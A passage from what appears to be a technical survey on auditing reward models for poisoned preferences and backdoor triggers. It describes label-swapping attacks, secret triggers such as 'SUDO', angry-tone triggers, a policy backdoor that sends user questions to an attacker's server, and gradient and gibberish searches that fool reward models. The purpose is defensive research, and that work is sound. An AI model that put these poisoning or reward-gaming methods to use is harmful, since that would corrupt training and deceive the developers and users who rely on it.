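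Such a miss would matter very little for this policy, because the training didn't amplify the content either. But the preference was still in the reward model, and a developer who later reused it with a policy that writes better could get a different outcome. A paired test on a list of company names that included Shell would have found the preference regardless of the policy.

Another experiment suggests a check that needs less computation. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to re-rank the poisoned policies' replies. At the start and after one round, the clean model selected few replies that mentioned the entity, even though the batches contained them and the poisoned model ranked them highly. It selected them often only once most of the replies mentioned the entity. An auditor with a second reward model could do the same with an existing batch by computing one more set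 of scores. The useful signal is the difference in how often the two models select replies that mention a given name, since a clean reward model may still score those replies well individually, as it did on the Reddit data. The check depends on the second reward model having separate training data, which is also the defence the paper recommends.

The auditor wouldn't have to guess the exact name, either. When the researchers replaced each entity with a similar one (Pepsi for Coca-Cola, BP for Shell), the poisoned reward models still scored the altered reply above the preferred one in 64% of assistant pairs and 75% of Reddit pairs. Part of the bonus extended to similar entities, so testing for one oil company has some chance of exposing a preference for another.

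All of these figures make the audit look more effective because the researchers poisoned the starting policy too. Before using any reward, they fine-tuned it on the preferred replies from the same data. Planted replies made up 5.1% of its Reddit examples and 2.3% of its assistant examples, so it had already been trained to mention Pfizer in answers about something else. The paper reports no run with a poisoned reward model and a clean policy, so the base rate for a clean policy is a guess. If it were 1 in 10,000, best-of-32 could raise it to 0.32% at most, or seven or eight replies in 2,350. Repeated rounds would compound the increase, but the largest first-round increase in the experiment was about sevenfold. Even at that rate, the entity would appear in only about 3% of replies after three rounds.

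Developers often use one dataset for both stages, so a poisoned starting policy is realistic. If an outside auditor substitutes a clean public model, it may lack the behavior that makes the planted preference visible.

### Preferences that wait for a trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned a reward model's training data so that the model would prefer the more harmful reply to any prompt containing a secret word. They took conversations in which people had marked the less harmful of two replies, added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts, and swapped the labels on those pairs. With 0.5% of the data altered, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. With 4% altered, it fell to about 30%, so the model usually scored the more harmful reply higher. Accuracy on prompts without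 the word held up even with 10% of the data poisoned. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well as "SUDO".

Optimizing responses to ordinary prompts can't reveal such a preference. Write the score as

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + b · T(x) · h(y)

Here s is the score an unpoisoned reward model would give, b is the bonus, T(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and h(y) is 1 if the response has the content the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. On a prompt without the trigger, the last term is zero for every response, so the highest-scoring responses are the same as under the unpoisoned model, and training converges to the same policy. Drawing more samples or training for longer won't reveal the bonus on these prompts, because both change only y and T depends only on x. A real reward model may also give a weak bonus on other prompts, but an auditor can't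 count on that.

The search therefore has to include the prompt, and it needs the right quantity to maximize. The raw score won't do, because a string may raise the scores of all the responses to a prompt together. What matters is whether it changes the gap between two of them. If y⁺ is the better response in a known pair, y⁻ the worse one and t the candidate string, the auditor can look for the t that maximizes the average, over many pairs, of

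[ r(x + t, y⁻) − r(x + t, y⁺) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ]

In the formula above, the honest scores cancel as long as s ignores the added string. The result is then b when t is the trigger and only y⁻ has the wanted content, and zero for any other string. Averaging over many prompts filters out strings that happen to distort the result of a single comparison.

An exhaustive search is manageable when the trigger is one token and the auditor knows what kind of behaviour to look for. Testing each of the 32,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary on 150 pairs takes about 9.6 million scores and no text generation. But each extra token multiplies the number of candidates by 32,000, so the search soon becomes infeasible for longer triggers.

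If the behaviour is also unknown, the auditor must find the trigger and the content together. The reward rises only when both are right, so a search that improves its guess step by step may have no partial progress to guide it. The auditor can instead draw one batch of responses, rescore it under each candidate trigger, and check whether the top-scoring response changes. With 100 prompts and 32 responses each, testing every single-token trigger would take about 100 million scores. It would still find only content that the policy had written at least once.

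A rare-word trigger is easier to find, though, when the auditor has the training prompts, because reinforcement learning teaches the policy to respond to a trigger only if the trigger appears in those prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the reward model's prompts, "SUDO" included, and even then they had to mislabel about 5% of the data before the behaviour carried over reliably to the policy. At that rate, an auditor who sampled 1,000 of the real training prompts would get about 50 with the trigger. Best-of-n sampling on those should produce harmful replies if the starting policy can write them, and the odd word at the end of each prompt would stand out.

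### The 2024 trigger-finding competition

The best-known test of trigger search used policies, so it bears on reward models only indirectly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which participants received five versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The organizers had trained each version to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed them. They poisoned 25% of the data, far more than an attack needs, to make the triggers strong.

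For each model, participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a clean reward model. In an audit, the reward model is itself under suspicion, so its scores can't be used to measure harm. A team searching a poisoned reward model would need something like the gap formula above, with pairs the team already trusts.

The score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, and lower was better. The total was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 submissions scored −33.4, and the next two scored −29.7 and −20.4. Three teams scored above 9, worse than the organizers had scored with random strings on a smaller set of questions.

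One entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. The winning team found a string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model that produced more harm than the planted trigger but shared no token with it. A developer could not have identified the planted trigger from that string.

The top two relied on a comparison that auditors can seldom make. All five models came from the same base model and had nearly the same training, apart from their triggers. A language model stores a vector for each token, and training on a trigger tens of thousands of times moves the vectors of its tokens. The winners compared each model with the others to find tokens whose vectors had moved unusually far in that model alone. For four of the models, this cut the candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62, and the possible five-token strings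 from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion, which made trial and error practical. Mitka's comparison turned up fragments such as "arm", "Is" and "Real", and he filled in the missing parts using a hint that some triggers were readable English.

The third-placed team evolved candidate strings to make harmful answers more likely, using examples from a poisoned model that was already public. It did not use the comparison between siblings. Its strings lowered the score by about 65% as much as the planted triggers did, compared with 91% for the winners.

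Rando and colleagues say that siblings will rarely be available in practice, and that it's unclear whether the methods work at lower poisoning rates. But a developer who trains its own reward model could make siblings by training several copies on separate parts of the preference data. If an attacker had contributed to only one part, the trigger tokens might stand out in the copy trained on that part. Nobody in the competition tried this on reward models, and it would multiply the cost of training them.

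### Looking up tokens one at a time

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 poisoned policies built on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

The crudest method did best. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based methods, which improve a string step by step, never found the trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that break a model's safeguards but have no connection to the trigger. This makes sense, since the gradient methods stop at any string that produces the behaviour,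 and many strings can do so in a language model.

However, the researchers made the look-up easier by putting the planted trigger in the pool of candidates and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. This is only a modest advantage for a one-token trigger, because a patient defender could test the whole vocabulary at both ends of the prompt. When the trigger is a phrase of several words, most of the difficulty is in finding the phrase, and the experiment skipped that step. The result shows that a real trigger usually stands out once somebody tests it, but not that a defender would find it.

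False alarms were common too. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the median irrelevant token got past the model's refusals 53% of the time. On a 4-billion-parameter model acting as a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. In another case, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false hits by measuring how a token changes the link between the input and the parameters responsible for the behaviour. Triggers weakened that link much more than jailbreaks did. They also argue that if almost any string can break a model, that is itself suspicious.

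The look-up should be easier to run on a reward model, because the auditor scores fixed pairs and doesn't have to generate answers. False alarms will probably be a problem here too. The public reward models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reversed some of their rankings after a light paraphrase or an added sentence, such as a claim that the response is safe. Since harmless edits can do this, a token that reverses a few rankings is weak evidence of an attack. A token is stronger evidence if it reverses most rankings, and far more than other tokens do.

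### Triggers in plain language

A search over tokens assumes that the trigger is a particular string. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger as the trigger instead. They generated several thousand angry remarks, attached some of them to violent requests in the preference data, and swapped the labels so that harmful answers were marked as preferred. The attack worked with angry wording that was not in the poisoned data. In most of their tests the policy learned directly from the preference pairs, but some used a reward model. In one reward-model test, with 10% of the data poisoned, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy gave harmful answers to 75% of violent requests that came with unfamiliar angry remarks, compared with 22% of normal prompts.

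The six existing defences tested did little to stop the attack on a smaller model trained without a reward model. The attack worked 76% of the time with no defence, 53% with the best defence and 70 to 75% with the others. A language model used to detect poisoned inputs did better the more the researchers told it about the trigger, so it is of little use to a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

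*ToxScreen* reports similar cases. A model poisoned with various ways of referring to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Another attack used the subject of the conversation as the trigger, so the model wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and nothing in the prompt looked unusual.

An audit that optimizes responses is more likely to encounter such triggers than "SUDO". Real users are sometimes angry, and they do ask about politicians, so a large and varied set of prompts will contain the trigger by accident. In an extreme example from *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the trigger was a question beginning with "How". The poisoned policy gave longer answers than a clean one to 70% of such questions, against 54% of other prompts. Any audit would include hundreds of "How" questions, but the effect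 is hard to notice because an auditor who pools all the prompts sees only a slight general increase in length.

An auditor can therefore find common triggers by sorting the prompts by topic, tone, format and opening words, then comparing the top-scoring answers between groups. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is both angry and violent, the auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one, and a single harmful answer among 3,000 will probably look like an isolated failure. The attacker also faces a trade-off, because a trigger common enough to activate often is likely to turn up in an audit.

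### Looking inside a poisoned reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* is one of the few recent studies to examine a poisoned reward model directly. It applied a sparse autoencoder to the public "SUDO" model, which was trained on 10% poisoned data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On the harmlessness data, a small classifier using these features distinguished triggered pairs from normal ones with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3%, close to guessing, when it used the model's raw activity.

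Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the correct ranking in 95% of the triggered pairs and left about 96% of the normal pairs correct. A related method pointed to the word "SUDO" as the source of the abnormal activity.

All of this required knowing the trigger. The classifier learned from examples that contained "SUDO", and the researchers identified the features by comparing prompts with and without it. The method therefore can't currently find an unknown trigger in a suspect reward model. It may be more useful as a second stage, for deciding which candidates from a token look-up are real triggers and which are noise.

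*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned language model to generate possible triggers that would make it answer a request it should refuse. This method can't be used on a reward model, because a reward model outputs a number instead of text.

### A sound reward and a poisoned policy

An attacker can also poison the starting policy and leave the reward unchanged. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned a policy so that it would occasionally send the user's question to an outside server, which the attacker controls and which returns correct answers. After the poisoning, the policy did this at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning with clean data and an untouched reward then reinforced the behavior, because correct answers earn more reward.

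A short run can miss the behavior. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did not contact the server in its training responses for the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so nearly every time. A 100-step trial would have looked clean. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the rise began around step 40, so an auditor can't treat any standard run length as safe. The outcome also depended on how firmly the earlier stage had established the behavior. With less poison in that stage, 600 steps of training on the Qwen model did not amplify it.

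The server could also teach a policy to favor a brand. Lai and colleagues had it add a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, to its correct answers. The Qwen policy copied the recommendation along with the answer, and training rewarded both. On separate questions about which printer to buy, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68% over 380 steps, while mentions of a rival brand fell from 64% to 21%. This part of the attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the recommendation.

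Inspecting the reward would not have revealed a preference for Bambu Lab, because the reward had none. Inspection would also miss the attack in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), which plants its trigger through the training data while fixed rules do the scoring. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, however, responses that contacted the server were already earning more reward than the others before they became more common. An auditor who runs a short trial should therefore record the average reward of rare behaviours as well as their frequency, and continue the run if a rare behaviour earns unusually high rewards.

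## Token search on public reward models

Token search needs no policy, and when the response is a single token, an auditor can try every one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tried every token on ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. As far as anyone knows, none of the ten had been poisoned, so the results also show how many odd preferences an auditor should expect in an ordinary reward model.

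### Scoring every one-word answer

Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model. All ten started as language models from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family.

The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers paired it with every token in a model's vocabulary, one at a time, and sorted the tokens by score. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000, including word fragments, foreign words, pieces of code, emoji and blank space. The researchers then repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

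The table gives the five highest-scoring answers for six of the models, counting different capitalizations as one word.

| Developer, base family and parameters | Highest-scoring answers to "greatest thing ever" |
|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma, 27 billion | love, joy, happiness, life, bliss |
| Ray2333, Gemma, 2 billion | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope |
| Ray2333, Llama, 3 billion | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
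| Ray2333, Llama, 8 billion | love, an end-of-text marker, subjective, life, exists |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination |
| RLHFlow, Llama, 8 billion | love, happiness, life, possibility, harmony |

Most of these are answers a person might give. A stranger one is "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. The small Gemma reward model gave it 4.22 points, against 4.56 for "LOVE". A policy would seldom produce it. When the researchers put the same question to Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, the twenty most probable first tokens included "love", "hope" and "wonder" but not "sonder". Best-of-32 sampling could easily have missed "sonder", even though exhaustive scoring ranks it near the top.

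The method does not account for grammar, though. The small Gemma model scored "miraculous" above "miracle", and the top twenty tokens for Ray2333's 8-billion-parameter Llama model included "InterruptedException", the name of a programming error.

Exhaustive scoring also shows the lowest-ranked tokens, which best-of-n sampling discards. The lowest-scoring answers from the small Gemma model were mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence, while those from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model were mostly broken code. Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. In the Llama model, a neutral word for gay people scored second lowest of all tokens. Christian and colleagues suspect that mentions of such groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data, and that the reward model therefore learned to penalize the words themselves. An attacker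 could use the same effect to make a policy avoid a rival's name, and an auditor who reads only the top-scoring tokens would miss it.

### Why similar reward models disagree

To compare the models with people, the researchers used data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia. Each reward model scored all of the roughly 7,500 items as answers to a similar question. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model agreed with the users about 65% of the time. The users ranked the item "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

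Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. An auditor looking for planted products would have investigated "Sports bra", though it probably wasn't planted.

Some of this disagreement comes from the language model each reward model is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, put 54 variants of the question to ten leading models. On the positive variants, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off. More data narrowed it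 further, but closing it took around 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. An auditor may therefore find nothing in the preference data that explains an odd preference.

The wording of the question also affects how the models score answers. When Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models separated pleasant words from one another more sharply than unpleasant ones. When they asked for the worst thing, five models separated unpleasant words more sharply. Answers like "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions, so the two rankings were not exact opposites.

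On the "best" question, all ten models also tended to score common English words higher. This is partly because pleasant words are common. After the researchers adjusted for that, the effect held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that it comes from the base model, which learned during pretraining which words are likely. Other things being equal, a rare brand name would score slightly lower.

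### Longer strings

With a Gemma vocabulary there are about 66 billion two-token answers, so nobody can score them all. Christian and colleagues turned to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to find strings that break a language model's safeguards. Adapted to a reward model, it works like this:

1. Start with a response of fixed length, such as a row of x's.
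2. Compute the gradient of the score at each position, and use it to estimate what every possible token swap would do.
3. Shortlist the most promising tokens for each position.
4. Draw a batch of single swaps from the shortlists and score each resulting string with the reward model.
5. Keep the string with the best score and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 2 treats the score as a straight line. If E(v) is the list of numbers that the model stores for token v, and g is the gradient at a position now holding token x, the estimated change from swapping x for v is

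g · ( E(v) − E(x) )

The gradient's estimate is accurate for tiny changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted and actual effects of shortlisted swaps in language models and measured an agreement of only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. The gradient therefore only produces a shortlist, and the search depends mostly on step 4 to find good swaps.

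Christian and colleagues borrowed three improvements from *Faster-GCG*, which they found especially important for strings of two to five tokens. The first subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between E(v) and E(x), since the estimate is least reliable for distant tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests, this raised the agreement to 0.29. The second makes better-ranked swaps more likely to be tried. The third keeps a record of every string already scored so that none is scored again. The original algorithm accepts the best swap in each batch even if the score falls, so it can leave a good string and return to it repeatedly, especially when the string is very short and there are few alternatives.

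For the "greatest thing" question, the search on the small Gemma model found "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.45, and "\*\* LOVE \*\*", which scored 9.05. The best single token had scored 4.56. Double asterisks mark bold type in Markdown, so the most likely explanation is that this reward model gives a large bonus for bold text. An auditor could check that with a paired test on ordinary responses.

Longer strings are harder to interpret. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", the search turned a row of x's into "Ultimate answer & undervalued: \*\* authentic Love.\*\* Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" (emoji omitted), which scored 9.68. One result for the question about the worst thing ever was "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. \*\* This famous response WINS!", which scored 7.52.

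Recognizable themes in these strings include bold type, friendliness, a claim of expertise and the suggestion that the question has no settled answer. Christian and colleagues confirm the last theme across several searches, in which answers that stress subjectivity scored well on both questions, particularly on "worst". But the strings don't show which words raise the score. "WINS!" could add two points or none. To find out, an auditor would have to delete the words one at a time and score what is left.

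The result also depends on the starting string. When the researchers started from a sentence saying that no best thing exists, the search ended with another string about subjectivity, which scored 9.34 points. Starting from the x's led to a similar score, 9.68, but quite different content. A search that ends without mentioning a brand is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward model rewards mentions of that brand.

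Results also vary a lot between reward models. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used a gradient search on process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, 100 optimized tokens raised one model's reward from 0.24 to 0.95. The best result for a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was a rise from 0.29 to 0.35, and the reward from a Qwen model of the same size fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The paper concludes that the Qwen model resists optimization, possibly because the lowest-scoring step sets the reward and raising one step's score lowered others. That may be right, but a search that got stuck would have produced the same result.

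### The search on Starling

Kwa and colleagues ran a token search in 2024 to find out whether real rewards have the heavy tails they warn about in their theorems. They tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia.

In the most realistic test, Llama 2-chat wrote 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, each continuing from five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The scores were roughly normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side. The researchers also applied the Hill estimator, which uses a sample's largest values to estimate how slowly the tail falls. The estimate should level off if the tail is heavy, but it never did. They then scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores again looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous because of one outlier. These tests provide little evidence about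 responses rarer than about one in 5,000, since 16,000 samples could easily contain none of them.

A faster variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient searched further into the tail, running for 1,000 rounds on strings of 133 tokens. Its best string scored 2.24, only about 2.6 points above Llama 2-chat's average. As calculated earlier, that string is far too improbable for training to reach.

Kwa and colleagues found something so remote because they searched for the highest reward alone. The most likely response of the exponentially tilted policy is instead the one that maximizes

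r(y) + β · log π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing y. An auditor who wants strings that training might reach could search for the highest value of the whole expression, using the developer's own β and starting policy.

In another experiment by Kwa and colleagues, training did reach an extreme reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on a reward model's score plus an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it wrote text crammed with them, and the reward passed a billion. Any policy already writes "the" often, so training could raise the count a little at a time and earn more at each step, but it can't reach the string from the token search through small changes that each raise the reward.

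The gain on Starling was small, but attacks on newer reward models can achieve large ones. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. They trained a language model to earn high scores from it, but used a fixed table to replace each token the language model wrote with another, so the reward model saw only gibberish. The method needs the reward model's scores but not its gradients. On 100 test prompts, the gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. All 800 gibberish responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

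It is unclear whether training could reach strings like these. At β = 0.5, a lead of 26 points offsets about 53 nats of improbability. Five random tokens are already about that improbable, and the attacker's responses could run to 2,048 tokens. But the gibberish repeats itself, and a language model can easily continue a repetition once it has begun, as with the repeated syllables that Dorman and colleagues found. These strings may therefore be easier to reach than their length suggests, though a policy would still have to write the first fragment by chance.

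### Would a planted name stand out?

A raw ranking of single tokens would probably not reveal a reward model's bonus for a brand name unless the bonus were very large. On the "greatest thing" question, the average token scored −5.3 with the small Gemma model, and the twentieth-best scored 3.9. A brand name that would otherwise get an average score needs a bonus of about nine points, or more than six standard deviations of the token scores, to reach the top twenty. It has to compete with "love", "joy" and every other word that answers the question.

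*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports this problem in a sentiment classifier poisoned to answer "positive" when it sees the phrase "Tell me seriously". The researchers ranked three-token combinations by how strongly each pushed the classifier toward that answer. The real trigger came 1,892nd, far behind combinations with naturally positive words such as "beautifully". A clean classifier's top combination scored almost as high as the poisoned one's, so the ranking couldn't be used to detect the poisoning either.

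Auditors can remove much of the competition from words like "love" by asking questions that call for a company name. On "Which drug company do you trust most?", company names compete with each other, and "love" no longer has an advantage. Auditors can also add a token's scores on a "best" question and a "worst" question. A planted preference without a trigger should raise a name's score on both, while "love" does well only on "best".

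The sums also produce false alarms. Christian and colleagues published them for tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share. For Ray2333's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Belgium" ranks fifth and "Denise" fourteenth. Nobody has suggested that an attacker planted either name, and neither ranking has an obvious explanation. An unexpected name near the top of such a list justifies running a paired test, but little more.

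A name that spans several tokens won't appear in the ranking. The 2026 follow-up had to leave out every word longer than one token when it reanalyzed the original token scores, which would almost certainly exclude "Coca-Cola". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) builds longer trigger phrases in language models by ranking single tokens, keeping the best ones, adding further tokens and trying every order. It excludes tokens that naturally lead to the suspected output, but warns that excluding too many can remove parts of the real trigger. With a reward model, this method would find a long name only if the first piece already received part of the bonus. Scoring a list of complete names, as the researchers did with the EloEverything items, avoids this problem but misses any name that isn't on the list.

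The name alone may also fail to raise the score. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned pairs trained the reward model to respond to the tone of a mention, and "Pfizer" on its own has no tone. The auditor would do better to put each name into a short sentence of praise and compare the scores.

All the single-token searches on public reward models used variants of one question about the best or worst thing, so a preference that applies only to medical or financial advice could be absent from their results. Adding questions is straightforward, but each one must have a sensible one-word answer and requires another pass through the whole vocabulary.

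There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which someone planted an entity's name in a reward model and then looked for it by token search. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which studied the "SUDO" reward model, inserted a known trigger rather than searching for one. Hughes and colleagues searched for planted triggers in policies rather than reward models, and single-token look-ups succeeded where gradient methods never did.

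The nearest thing to a test is in the 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues, and it also used a policy. They trained a small Gemma chat model to answer "greatest thing" questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared it with the original on questions held out from training. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q the altered model's, the measure they settled on is

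½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The second factor is the change in log-probability. This change can be large for no interesting reason when neither model would ever write the token, so the first factor reduces the weight of such tokens. Four of the eight measures tested, including this one, placed all ten planted words in the top ten when the chat format matched the one used in training.

This was an easy case, since the words were single tokens and the altered model had trained for 50 passes on those answers. But the comparison should also work on reward models. An auditor would put the scores from the candidate and a clean reward model on the same scale, then subtract the clean model's score for each token from the candidate's, and "love" would largely cancel out. The clean model should come from the same base model as the candidate. If one came from Gemma and the other from Llama, "love"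 and "freedom" could top the list of differences even if nobody had planted anything.

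## Training or steering a model to find a reward model's errors

An auditor can also use a second reward model to guide a search through whole responses, by training a language model to write responses that the candidate reward model scores high and the second one scores low. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, Adv-RM, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They compared it with training a policy on the candidate's score for longer than usual. Adv-RM exposed errors on about 99% of prompts, while the longer training exposed them on about 8%.

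### How Adv-RM works

Adv-RM takes an ordinary chat model and trains it by reinforcement learning on an altered reward. Let r₁ be the candidate's score and r₂ the reference's, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T(x) be the average score that the candidate gives the starting policy's responses to prompt x. A response y then earns

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) is above T(x)

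r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

T(x) is a floor, and C is a 25-point penalty for responses that score below it. Without the floor, the policy could earn a high reward by writing terrible responses that both reward models score low.

Two reward models can disagree about a response that both score highly, so Bukharin and colleagues decided against rewarding disagreement alone. They set λ well above 1 (they tried 8, 10 and 12) so that a low score from the reference model counts for much more than a high score from the candidate model.

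A filter then keeps a response only if the candidate scores it above the floor and the disagreement, r₁ − λr₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's responses.

The filter is useful because only large disagreement indicates poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 among ordinary samples from the starting policy and −0.70 among Adv-RM's responses. An auditor who only compares two reward models' scores on a best-of-n batch will therefore learn little about which responses are bad, although the comparison may still reveal a favoured name.

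### What over-training missed

For their main test, Bukharin and colleagues copied the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family as the gold model. They relabelled a public preference dataset with the gold model and trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, one as the candidate and one as the reference. The two differed only in the order of their training data.

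The researchers counted an error when the candidate and the gold model ranked two responses in opposite orders. A stricter count included only responses that the candidate scored above the starting policy's average and the gold model scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. The over-training run lasted 150 steps, three times as long as the run that produced the best policy. The researchers also tried two older attacks on text classifiers, one that swaps words for synonyms and one that rewrites the text in another style.

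| Search method | Errors, training prompts | Strict count | Errors, test prompts | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-training | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Synonyms | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Change of style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Over-training did badly at finding the reward model's errors because most of the responses it produced were good. Bukharin and colleagues describe them as often high in quality, with small quirks such as too much formatting. A policy that starts out competent can raise its score by writing better answers, and while that works, training does little to push it toward exploiting the reward model's errors.

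The comparison favours Adv-RM somewhat, since it drew four responses per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement. But without this filtering, Adv-RM still succeeded 73% of the time on the strict count, against 2.9% for over-training. The other two parts of the design contributed more. Success fell to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models and to zero without the floor.

The 8% figure is a useful and fairly reassuring forecast of training, because it indicates that even a run of triple length would mostly produce decent answers. It is much less useful for finding the reward model's faults, because the auditor would have to find the one bad response in twelve without a gold model. A short RL run, which optimizes less, would probably produce even fewer bad responses.

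### Three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They used NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model as the reference, except when they were attacking that model, when they used one of NVIDIA's in-house reward models instead. Four people judged 50 responses per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts.

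| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 80% is a fair average of the human judgments, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the errors in the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses can fool language-model judges too. The Nemotron model was built on Llama, so it may share some blind spots with that judge. The scoring rule also lowered the 24% figure, because a judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation.

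Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks found on one model mostly failed on the others, so finding no errors in one reward model is weak evidence that another has none, even if both come from the same developer.

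These faults are accidental, and no competent attacker would plant faults like them. Nobody seems to have published a test of Adv-RM on a reward model with a planted preference.

Each search meant training an adversarial policy for about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, the same as the ordinary training run it was meant to protect. The full process used three times as much compute as conventional training (672 GPU-hours against 224) because it included two rounds of searching and retraining the reward model.

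Retraining the reward model gave some evidence that the search had found faults related to those that ordinary training later exploits, even though the search's responses were far stranger. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an adversarial response marked as the worse one. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit it, but their peak quality rose only slightly in the test with the gold model.

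*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Language-model judges preferred policies trained on adversarially hardened reward models to policies trained on the original reward model. This was true even for the most heavily hardened version, which had a worse loss on held-out preference data than the original.

### When both reward models share the fault

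A little algebra shows how much Adv-RM depends on its reference. Suppose that both reward models measure quality q correctly, but the candidate adds a bonus b for mentioning a certain brand. A response without the brand must have quality of at least T to stay above the floor, and it earns the most when its quality is exactly T:

T − λT

With the brand, quality can drop to T − b while the candidate's score stays at T. The reference's score drops by b, so the response earns

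T − λ(T − b)

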